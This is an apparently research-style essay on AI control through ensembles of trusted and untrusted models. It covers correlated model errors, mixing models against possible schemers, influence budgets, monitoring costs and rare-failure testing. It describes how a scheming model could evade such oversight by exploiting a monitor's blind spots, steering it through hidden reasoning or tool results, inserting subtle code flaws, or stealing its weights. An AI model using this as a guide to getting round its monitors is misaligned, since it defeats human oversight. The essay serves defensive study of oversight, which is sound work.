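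Knight and Leveson consider the possibility that ordinary testing catches unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, which come from difficult parts of the problem or from widespread misconceptions. If so, testing each model of an ensemble more thoroughly would raise the share of remaining errors that the models have in common. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application, and that N-version programming could still help, though less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and the researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

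Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. The million further tests produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority votes by three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But about a third of the trios failed at least once, and those averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio. In most of them, two programs with the same bug had probably outvoted a correct one.

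*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of everyday programming, which gave twelve models 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. On edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept, 72% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. This is a bad sign for oversight, where rare situations matter most.

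### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. (The 60% in the example above instead measures how often one model fails when the other does.) More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different developers and architectures.

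Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define one called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each samples from its own distribution, averaged over the questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8, and each question has four options. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.75, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

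Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a reason not to have a model closely related to the untrusted model choose between drafts. The researchers note that their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

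Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they fall on exactly the same items. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

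independent judges. The table gives the results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

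If two judges have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that one errs when the other does is $p + \rho(1-p)$. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, this chance is about 60%, so the figure in the opening example is realistic for leading models.

Part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers, because good judges all appear to err when the answer key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference answers hardly changed the correlation among open models, but such mistakes inflate the correlation more when judges are accurate. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4%, the measured correlation would be about 0.46.

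The pairs that look most like an oversight ensemble, a leading model with a small open one, had a correlation of only 0.07. That is encouraging, but the small judges were wrong about a third of the time on a choice between two options, so many of their errors were probably close to random. Low correlation helps little if the weaker model can't tell the leading model's mistakes from its correct choices. At these accuracies, the small judge would still repeat about 43% of the mistakes and reject about a third of the correct choices.

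Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values.

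Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. If the third fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two does, all three never fail together. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, but an operator with several trusted models should still count joint failures directly.

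All of these studies measure unintentional mistakes, so their correlations may be a poor guide to deliberate harm. The cautious assumption is that a hostile model finds the trusted model's blind spots, so only the trusted model's failure rate matters. A max-divergence budget already accounts for this because it holds whatever the untrusted model predicts, but an estimate that multiplies two error rates does not.

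### Several different models or copies of one

An operator who cannot fully trust any model could run many copies of the most trusted one or a mixture of different ones. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* discusses this choice for models that might be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing their own goals. Copies of one model are probably all scheming or all honest. A mixture is more likely to include at least one honest model, but also more likely to include at least one scheming model.

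Whether a mixture of models is better than copies of the most trusted model depends on how the danger grows with the share of scheming models. In some situations, a single honest model can prevent a catastrophe, perhaps by pointing out a backdoor that another model wrote or by revealing an ability that the others hide. A mixture is better in these situations because the danger comes mostly from having no honest models. In other situations, a single scheming model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by leaking secrets or adding a security hole, so copies of the most trusted model are better. The essay's author thinks the first kind of situation is more common.

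A numerical model in the essay has ten types of AI. There is a 20% chance that all of them scheme and a 20% chance that none do. Otherwise they scheme independently, with a 10% chance for the most trusted type and a 20% chance for each of the others. Using only the most trusted type gives a 26% risk of catastrophe. If the danger grows with the fifth power of the share of schemers, the best mixture gives the most trusted type about 19% of the work and lowers the risk to about 20%. If the danger is proportional to that share, the same mixture raises the risk to 31%. Even in the favourable case, nearly all of the 20% risk comes from the possibility that every type schemes, which no mixture can reduce.

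One commenter doubts that the benefit is so clear. Suppose a single model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model monitored by a copy of itself would succeed in stealing its own weights 30% of the time. Using the single model then carries a 15% risk, and a half-and-half mixture that certainly contains a misaligned model has to do better than that. The commenter thinks that giving the misaligned model half as many opportunities would barely help, and that a different kind of monitor might help more, but perhaps not enough to halve the risk. The commenter still favours mixtures, because one model can act while others check it, and the operator can stop using a model that behaves suspiciously.

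Adding members to an ensemble that averages their outputs can make it more dangerous, because harm is proportional to the share of harmful members. If each member has a veto, extra members add protection, since one honest member is enough to block a harmful output. However, the ensemble then also rejects more good outputs. If three trusted models each independently reject 10% of good responses, together they reject 27%.

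### What a weaker model rejects

The second assumption is harder to defend. A weak model also gives low probability to good ideas it would not have had, like the correct proof in the first section's example. A strict limit therefore removes the ability the operator is paying for.

*Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether a model accepts another's tokens depends little on their quality. In one test, Llama 3.1 405B checked answers written by GPT-4o and accepted each token only if it matched Llama's own first choice. The answers were good, but Llama accepted only about two tokens before its first rejection. It also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in summaries that people had written for Wikipedia. Usually the large model checks the small one's text. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama instead checked text by the 405-billion one, the checker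 accepted slightly fewer tokens, even though the text was better.

Requiring a match with the first choice is a strict test, and a budget or a lenient veto would accept more. Bachmann and colleagues went further by replacing the comparison of probabilities with a judgement of correctness. When they made Llama begin by stating that the capital of France is Berlin, it went on to correct itself, so its internal state after reading a wrong token contained a sign of the error. They trained a small classifier on such states, using 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. With this classifier, the 8-billion-parameter model could draft for the 405-billion-parameter one at up to nine times the normal speed with about the same quality.

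A trusted model could use a similar classifier to accept good ideas it would not have produced. But the large model did the checking in these experiments, and a small model can flag only the errors it understands. The classifier also doesn't bound harm, so an operator who replaced a budget with it would lose the budget's guarantee.

A strict limit does the most damage at a few decisive tokens. On mathematics problems, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a reasoning model with 8 billion. Their predictions differed strongly at only a few tokens, mostly near the start of the answer. When the large model generated just the 8% of tokens where the predictions differed most and the small model generated the rest, the pair recovered most of the large model's ability.

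A rule that follows the trusted model wherever the two models disagree most would remove exactly those tokens. In a 500-token answer, 8% is 40 tokens. If the trusted model gives each of them a probability of one in eight, making them all nearly certain takes 3 bits per token, or 120 bits in total. A limit of 10 bits for the whole response would keep a one-in-a-billion harm below about one in a million, but it would be enough to make only three of the 40 tokens nearly certain.

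### What disagreement reveals

The decisive tokens in that experiment were mostly signs of difficulty. Words that plan the next step made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14% of those with the greatest disagreement, and the small model's uncertainty was usually high at the same points. Disagreement also predicted wrong answers. When the small model had given one right and one wrong answer, a score based on the 100 tokens with the most disagreement identified the wrong one 77% of the time on one set of problems and 85% on another, compared with 72% and 82% for the small model's own uncertainty.

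In other cases, disagreement between models mostly reflects style. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a search for differences in behaviour between two models at the tokens where their KL divergence was highest. Most of the differences it found were in formatting, such as one model starting a heading where the other used bold type. High divergence can also be a sign of memorised text, such as the opening of a famous novel.

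*Imprinting* (2026) compares a version of Qwen3-32B that accepts harmful requests with one that avoids them. The two diverged at about 2% of tokens. Under the stricter of two definitions of divergence, function words (such as "the" and "of") were about twice as common as usual among the harm-avoiding model's divergent tokens, and content words were less common than usual. Models that differ in their attitude to harm may therefore diverge at very few tokens, often at words that don't themselves suggest harm.

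Giving both models the same formatting instructions should remove some harmless disagreement, but it won't show whether the remaining disagreement comes from a hard problem or a harmful answer.

### Harm made of ordinary tokens

Models can also agree when the output is harmful. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, most of the shared failures came from programs that calculated the circle passing through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. The formula is standard, and every line of the code looks normal. A trusted model with the same misunderstanding would give each token a high probability, and so would one that followed the code line by line without comparing the result with the specification. Scoring the whole passage at once would not help either model detect the error.

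Other flaws come down to a single character. One program in the 1986 experiment used `y[i]` where it should have used `y[j]`, and this made it fail 1,297 of the million tests. A trusted model is unlikely to give such a slip a tiny probability, because people and models often make similar ones. Suppose a long program has 100 places where one wrong token would create a flaw, and the trusted model gives the wrong token a probability of one in a thousand at each. It then writes a flawed program by accident about 10% of the time. If the ensemble lets an untrusted model double the probability of any token, the untrusted model can raise this to 18%. If the limit is six bits per token, a factor of 64, it can raise it to more than 99%. Limits on probability work much better against harms that the trusted model is very unlikely to produce by accident.

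### Choosing the members

Using models from different developers or with different architectures reduces shared errors only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, the baseline rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers was about 40%. With other features held constant, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Goel and colleagues found signs that even Mamba, an architecture quite different from the usual transformer, may not add much diversity.

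*The Case for Mixed Deployment* sensibly recommends varying the training data and objectives as well as the developer. It also recommends varying the instructions given to each model, but the evidence for that is poor. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing prompting styles hardly improved the gain from voting, and in Hossain and colleagues' main test, prompt style made no measurable difference to error correlation. The essay also suggests making several variants of one base model late in its training, because separate pretraining runs are so expensive. This is the wrong way to save money on an oversight ensemble, since every variant could inherit a misconception or a planted backdoor from the base.

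A builder can also compare the models' writing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They corrected for character frequency and compared the result with the models' errors on ten other benchmarks. Shared wrong answers, corrected for chance, were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. Differences in meaning showed no such trend. After controls for ability and meaning, the association was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, so the measure is better for shortlisting models than for making a final choice.

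The final choice of trusted model should depend on how the candidates treat good and harmful answers, because a very different model may fail independently and still be useless. A builder can collect expert-confirmed good answers from the untrusted model, along with examples of the harm in question, and calculate how many bits of budget each candidate needs to make each one likely. Suppose candidate A needs 12 bits for a typical good answer and 30 for a typical flaw, while candidate B needs 25 and 32. A is safer, even though B gives flaws a lower probability, because a budget just large enough for good answers would let a flaw reach a probability of only about one in 260,000 with A, compared with one in 128 with B.

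The builder should also measure how often the candidate fails in cases where the untrusted model has failed, because the candidate's average failure rate can obscure how often both fail together. This takes a lot of data. If the untrusted model fails in 1% of cases, 10,000 cases yield only about 100 failures, and a candidate that catches all of them could still miss up to about 3% of such failures. These tests also don't cover an untrusted model that chooses to fail where the candidate is likely to miss it.

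## Running and testing the ensemble

To run an ensemble token by token, an operator needs each model's probabilities at every step, and every model must have read the same output so far. Companies that sell access to the strongest models mostly do not reveal those probabilities.

### Access to probabilities

An operator who has a model's weights can read all of its logits, but one who uses it through a company's interface gets only what the company returns.

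According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, a request can return the log-probabilities of at most 20 tokens per position, covering the visible message but not the hidden reasoning before it. They are available only when reasoning is switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log-probabilities.

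Google introduced log-probabilities and then dropped them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message that the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro does not support them. J_Kvt reports the same problem with Gemini 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. Google's newer Interactions interface has no field for requesting them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

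Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. Anthropic's guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. The guide's Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists log-probabilities among the ignored fields.

A short list of token probabilities from the untrusted model can still be enough if the operator runs the trusted model T on its own hardware. The operator caps each listed probability at $a$ times T's probability for that token, then distributes the leftover probability across tokens in proportion to T's probabilities. As with the single-token veto, no token can then exceed $a+1$ times its probability under T. This limit holds even if the listed probabilities are wrong, as long as they sum to at most 1, because the operator draws the token itself. A veto on tokens that the untrusted model has drawn is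 less robust to wrong probabilities. Suppose the untrusted model always proposes a harmful token, but the interface reports the token's probability as 0.001, the same as T's. Because the two probabilities match, the acceptance rule accepts the token every time.

The interface must also let the operator resend the text so far after each token and have the model continue from there. If each request took 0.2 seconds, a 500-token response would take 100 seconds. A practical ensemble therefore needs the weights of both models, so if either model is closed, its developer has to run the ensemble.

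### Prompts, caches and hidden reasoning

Each model needs the prompt in its own chat format, with its own special tokens. Each also caches intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text at every step. A cache can stop matching the output when the ensemble changes a model's draft. In an example from Yun and colleagues, a model drafts "The answer is Incorrect" and the ensemble changes the last word to "Correct", but the model's cache still contains "Incorrect". Their method removes the most recent entries from every cache after each combination, and each model then processes the corrected text. In an oversight ensemble, a stale cache would make the trusted model predict from text that the user never sees, so the limit would apply to the wrong distribution.

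The trusted model's prompt can also include instructions that the untrusted model does not get. Chawla and colleagues tested three versions of this prompt for AlignBeam's anchor on 167 harmful requests. A classifier rated 82.6% of the responses harmless when the anchor had no instruction and 91.6% when it had a two-line safety instruction. A 45-line instruction did no better. Because the prompt changes the trusted distribution, the operator has to test the trusted model's safety with the same prompt that the ensemble uses.

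Hidden reasoning poses a harder choice. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the untrusted model's reasoning and $y$ the final text. Suppose the trusted model never sees the reasoning, and the ensemble keeps every final text within a factor of $2^k$ of the probability that the trusted model gives it from the prompt alone. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r U(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r) \le 2^k\,T(y \mid x)$$

The limit holds whatever the reasoning contains. However, a model that isn't given the steps leading to a correct answer may assign that answer a very low probability, so the operator may need a larger budget.

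If the trusted model does read the reasoning, good answers become less surprising, but the limit becomes

$$P(y \mid x) \le 2^k \sum_r U(r \mid x)\,T(y \mid x, r)$$

and the untrusted model chooses $r$. It could write an argument for a flawed method that makes the trusted model far more likely to use that method. The operator could close this gap by applying the limit to the reasoning too, but then thousands of extra tokens would share the budget. Ten bits spread over 10,000 reasoning tokens is a thousandth of a bit each. Hiding the reasoning seems best when the output is a short answer or a choice among a few actions, and the trusted model would often consider the right one anyway.

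The limit must cover tool calls because they are how the ensemble acts. Their results then enter both models' prompts, so the untrusted model can also influence the trusted one through them, for example through a file it helped write earlier. A single max-divergence budget for the whole task covers this case, because a tool returns the same result to the same command whichever model issued it. The probabilities of the results therefore cancel out of the ratio between the ensemble's probability and the trusted model's.

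### What it costs

The table shows measured generation times relative to a single model. The comparisons use different tasks and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Trusted or helper model | Main model | Hardware | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding, tokens | 1.8B | 70B | Two H200s | 1.1 |
| Anchored Decoding, bytes, no prefix debt | 1.8B | 70B | H200s | 1.2 |
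| Anchored Decoding, bytes, with prefix debt | 1.8B | 70B | H200s | 1.5 |
| AlignBeam, one draft, no judge | 3B | 7–8B | One RTX 6000 Pro | About 2 |
| AlignBeam, three drafts and a judge | 3B | 7–8B | One RTX 6000 Pro | 4.6–6.6 |
| SAFE | 7–8B | 7–8B | One RTX 3090 per model | About 1 |

The ensemble in the first row has little overhead because its trusted model is so small. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so adding TinyComma to Llama 3.1 70B increases the arithmetic by only 2.6%. He and colleagues attribute the rest of the slowdown to moving data and keeping the models synchronised. By the same calculation, a 7-billion-parameter trusted model would add 10% to the arithmetic, and one as large as the untrusted model would double it.

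The two byte-level figures understate the slowdown because they compare the ensemble with Llama also generating one byte at a time. Byte-level generation took nearly five times as long as normal generation in a test by Hayase et al., so the ensemble probably takes closer to six times as long as normal generation. The prefix debt also requires byte probabilities at every position in the prompt, which raised the wait for the first byte from 0.19 to 3.6 seconds. He et al. suggest leaving out the prefix debt or, when the prompts are known in advance, calculating it beforehand.

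With Llama 3.1 8B, AlignBeam took 16.9 seconds per response instead of 3.3. It spends about 69% of its time completing the three drafts and about 30% mixing the two models' predictions. The single-draft version keeps about 80% of the gain in refusals. SAFE is fast partly because it combines the models at few tokens, but this also makes it weaker for oversight.

An ensemble can save time by drafting and checking tokens, as in speculative decoding. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checks drafted tokens against the models' combined distribution instead of either model's own, and the models can take turns drafting. Fu and colleagues prove that this is never slower than a standard ensemble, and they measured speeds 1.11 to 2.23 times as high. Yun and colleagues point out that the method requires models with the same tokenizer.

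This approach fits an influence budget well. If no token may exceed $2^k$ times its trusted probability, the overlap between the ensemble and the trusted model is at least $2^{-k}$:

$$\sum_y \min\big(P(y), T(y)\big) \ge \sum_y 2^{-k} P(y) = 2^{-k}$$

The overlap is also the rate at which the ensemble accepts tokens drafted by the trusted model. With a limit of one bit per token, the ensemble would accept each drafted token at least half the time, and a four-token draft would yield at least 1.9 tokens on average per pass of the untrusted model. If the trusted model is small enough, the ensemble could run faster than the untrusted model alone, and a tighter limit would make it faster still.

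Ensembles also differ in how long the user waits. One that limits every token can show its text immediately, while AlignBeam has to finish all three drafts first.

### Classifiers as an alternative

The main alternative is a streaming classifier, a separate model that reads the response as the untrusted model writes it and stops the response when the estimated risk of harm passes a threshold. It needs only the text, so it works with models that don't expose probabilities. It is also not designed to block a good idea merely because a weaker model would not have produced it.

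Most published comparisons test classifiers on prompts, which is an easier job in some ways because the text is complete. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, ran five of them on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless prompts:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94% | 64% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 92% |
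| Granite Guardian | 89% | 92% |
| GuardAdvisor | 86% | 95% |

The last of these is their own model, and some of its test prompts came from datasets that also supplied its training data. It adds a warning to the prompt instead of blocking it, which lengthened the total response time by 2–10%, much less than most ensembles do. Chawla and colleagues report that filtering with LlamaGuard made generation 3.9 to 6 times slower, but they measured this in a set-up built for three drafts, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a classifier that reads one response would slow generation.

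When harmful requests are rare, most flagged requests are false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. At the rates in the table, WildGuard would flag 89 of those, along with about 83,000 harmless requests. Ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than the test prompts, but an operator would still need a false-alarm rate far below 8%.

Checking prompts cannot stop sabotage, because the request for a program is harmless and only the response contains the flaw. A classifier that reads responses could catch an obvious flaw, but unlike a max-divergence budget, it does not limit flaws it cannot recognise.

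An operator can use both the ensemble and a classifier. If the classifier only blocks the ensemble's responses and never triggers a new attempt, it can only lower the probability of harm, so the ensemble's limit on that probability still holds.

None of the studies behind these figures reports a developer using an ensemble for oversight in production. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 describes a different safeguard for GPT-6 Astra, in which monitoring systems check for misalignment asynchronously and raise alerts. Because this monitoring does not delay the output, a harmful command could run before an alert arrives.

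### Comparing the ensemble with simpler systems

An ensemble has to justify its cost against simpler ways of using the same models. The operator can run five systems on the same requests and plot harm against usefulness for each:

- the trusted model alone
- the untrusted model alone
- the untrusted model with an output classifier
- a router that sends each request to one of the two models
- the ensemble

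The last three have an adjustable setting, so each produces a curve instead of a single point.

The ensemble should be compared with a router because even a random router can balance usefulness against safety. Suppose the trusted model solves 20% of tasks and never causes harm, while the untrusted model solves 80% and causes harm in 10%. Sending a random half of the requests to each model solves 50% and causes harm in 5%. Other splits give results on the straight line between the two models. An ensemble that solves 50% with 5% harm has therefore gained nothing by combining predictions. A router that recognises which requests the trusted model can handle would be harder to beat.

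The operator should make this plot twice, once with the ordinary untrusted model and once with a version that its developers have trained to misbehave in a known way. The first plot shows only how the ensemble handles accidents, and an ensemble can appear to handle accidents very well while having no effect on deliberate harm.

Abstentions and refusals need their own counts. As in the consensus sampling example, a system that seldom answers can have a low rate of harm per request but a high rate per answer. The operator should report both rates, along with the share of harmless requests that go unanswered. A weak trusted model can lead the system to answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. When Chawla and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 0.5-billion-parameter anchor, the pair refused 71% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 63% of the harmless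 ones in OR-Bench-Hard. With a 7-billion-parameter anchor, it refused 95% and 41%.

Response length also matters. Chawla and colleagues stopped every response in their safety tests after 150 tokens, which sometimes cut the model off during a long preamble, before it had refused or complied. A test of sabotage would have to let the model finish writing the program and then run it.

Small test sets can also give misleading results. On a set of 62 harmful requests, AlignBeam's refusal rate was 79%, 73% and 65% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. On a combined set of 687 requests, it stayed between 90% and 91%. A test needs about 4,700 requests per system to detect the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% four times out of five.

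### Checking the limit

The mathematical limit applies to the rule as written, but the software may not implement that rule correctly. A mistake in the tokenizer conversion, the cache or the temperature could loosen the limit without changing any benchmark score. A builder can look for such mistakes by replacing the untrusted model with a small program that always assigns nearly all of its probability to one harmless, recognisable phrase.

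Suppose the trusted model would start a response with this phrase once in 10,000 attempts, and the budget allows a factor of 16. The ensemble should then start with the phrase at most 0.16% of the time. In 100,000 runs, the phrase should appear no more than 160 times on average, and more than 200 appearances would be strong evidence of a mistake.

A max-divergence budget also allows a direct check on every response, without counting. For the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that the ensemble emitted, the total log-ratio must stay within the budget $K$:

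$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P_t(y_t)}{T_t(y_t)} \le K$$

A single response above the limit proves that something is wrong. The trusted probabilities should come from a separate, unmodified run of the trusted model, since the ensemble's own copy would repeat the ensemble's mistakes. This check takes little enough compute to continue in production. A KL budget can't be checked this way, because it limits only the average of this sum and individual responses may exceed it.

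The substitute program should have several versions, since each can expose different mistakes. One version can give every other token almost no probability, which tests whether renormalising raises the phrase above its ceiling. Another can copy the trusted model for a hundred tokens before pushing the phrase, which tests how the ensemble handles saved allowance. The tests should also include the phrase as a special token, inside a tool call, and in text that the two tokenizers split differently.

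### How many trials are enough

Even with correct software, the limit depends on how often the trusted model causes harm, and the operator has to estimate that from tests. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

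Observing no failures in 30,000 trials supports a failure rate below about one in 10,000. A single failure raises that upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the operator would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to one in 10,000.

The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Sampling a hundred responses to each of 300 prompts also gives 30,000 trials, but it provides little evidence about a failure that only a few unusual prompts would cause.

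The number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. The earlier example of a budget that allows a factor of 1,000 assumed that the trusted model causes harm only once in a billion responses. Showing such a low rate by sampling takes three billion trials without any harm. At 3.3 seconds each, the time Llama 3.1 8B took in Chawla and colleagues' test, one graphics card handling one response at a time would need more than 300 years.

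### Estimating rare failures

A method from 2026 called logit path extrapolation tries to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. It needs a less safe variant of the model, in which the failure is common, and blends the two models' logits:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{model}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{variant}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the original model, and at 0 it is the variant. The method works in three steps:

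1. It starts near the original model and lowers $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, with ten responses at each step, until at least half of the responses are failures.
2. It then moves back towards the original model, drawing up to 100 responses at each step, until it sees no failures.
3. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, using only the rates below 50%, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

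For example, suppose the failure rate is 30% at 0.5, 10% at 0.55 and 3% at 0.6. It falls by a factor of about three at each step, so eight more such steps would bring it to about three in a million.

The first test used Qwen3 4B and a variant without the internal signal that triggers refusals. The prompts were harmful ones that the original model had never complied with in 100 attempts, and the task was to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also did better than importance sampling, which draws responses from the variant and reweights them.

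That result is about ranking prompts by risk and does not provide an upper limit on the failure rate. The straight line is an observed but unproven pattern, and a small error in its slope becomes a large error over a long extrapolation. In the example, a fall by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3 at each step would raise the estimate from about 3 in a million to about 20 in a million.

The variant must also fail in the same way as the original. Suppose the variant often writes programs with one kind of security flaw, while the original's rare failures are of another kind. Blending in the variant would make the first kind more common and might leave the second unchanged. The line would then describe the variant's kind of failure, which hardly matters for the original model, instead of the original's own.

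For an oversight ensemble, the operator would apply the method to the trusted model, because the limit multiplies that model's failure rate. The ensemble itself offers another test. Rearranging the max-divergence inequality gives

$$T(E) \ge \frac{P(E)}{2^K}$$

where $E$ is the set of harmful responses and $K$ is the total budget in bits. The operator can train the untrusted model to cause a harmless stand-in for the real harm as often as possible within the budget. If it succeeds in 10% of responses with a budget of 20 bits, the trusted model must produce the same result at least once in about ten million attempts by itself, which would disprove an assumed rate of one in a billion. If the attack fails, the trusted model may be safe, or the training may not have found the responses where it is weakest.
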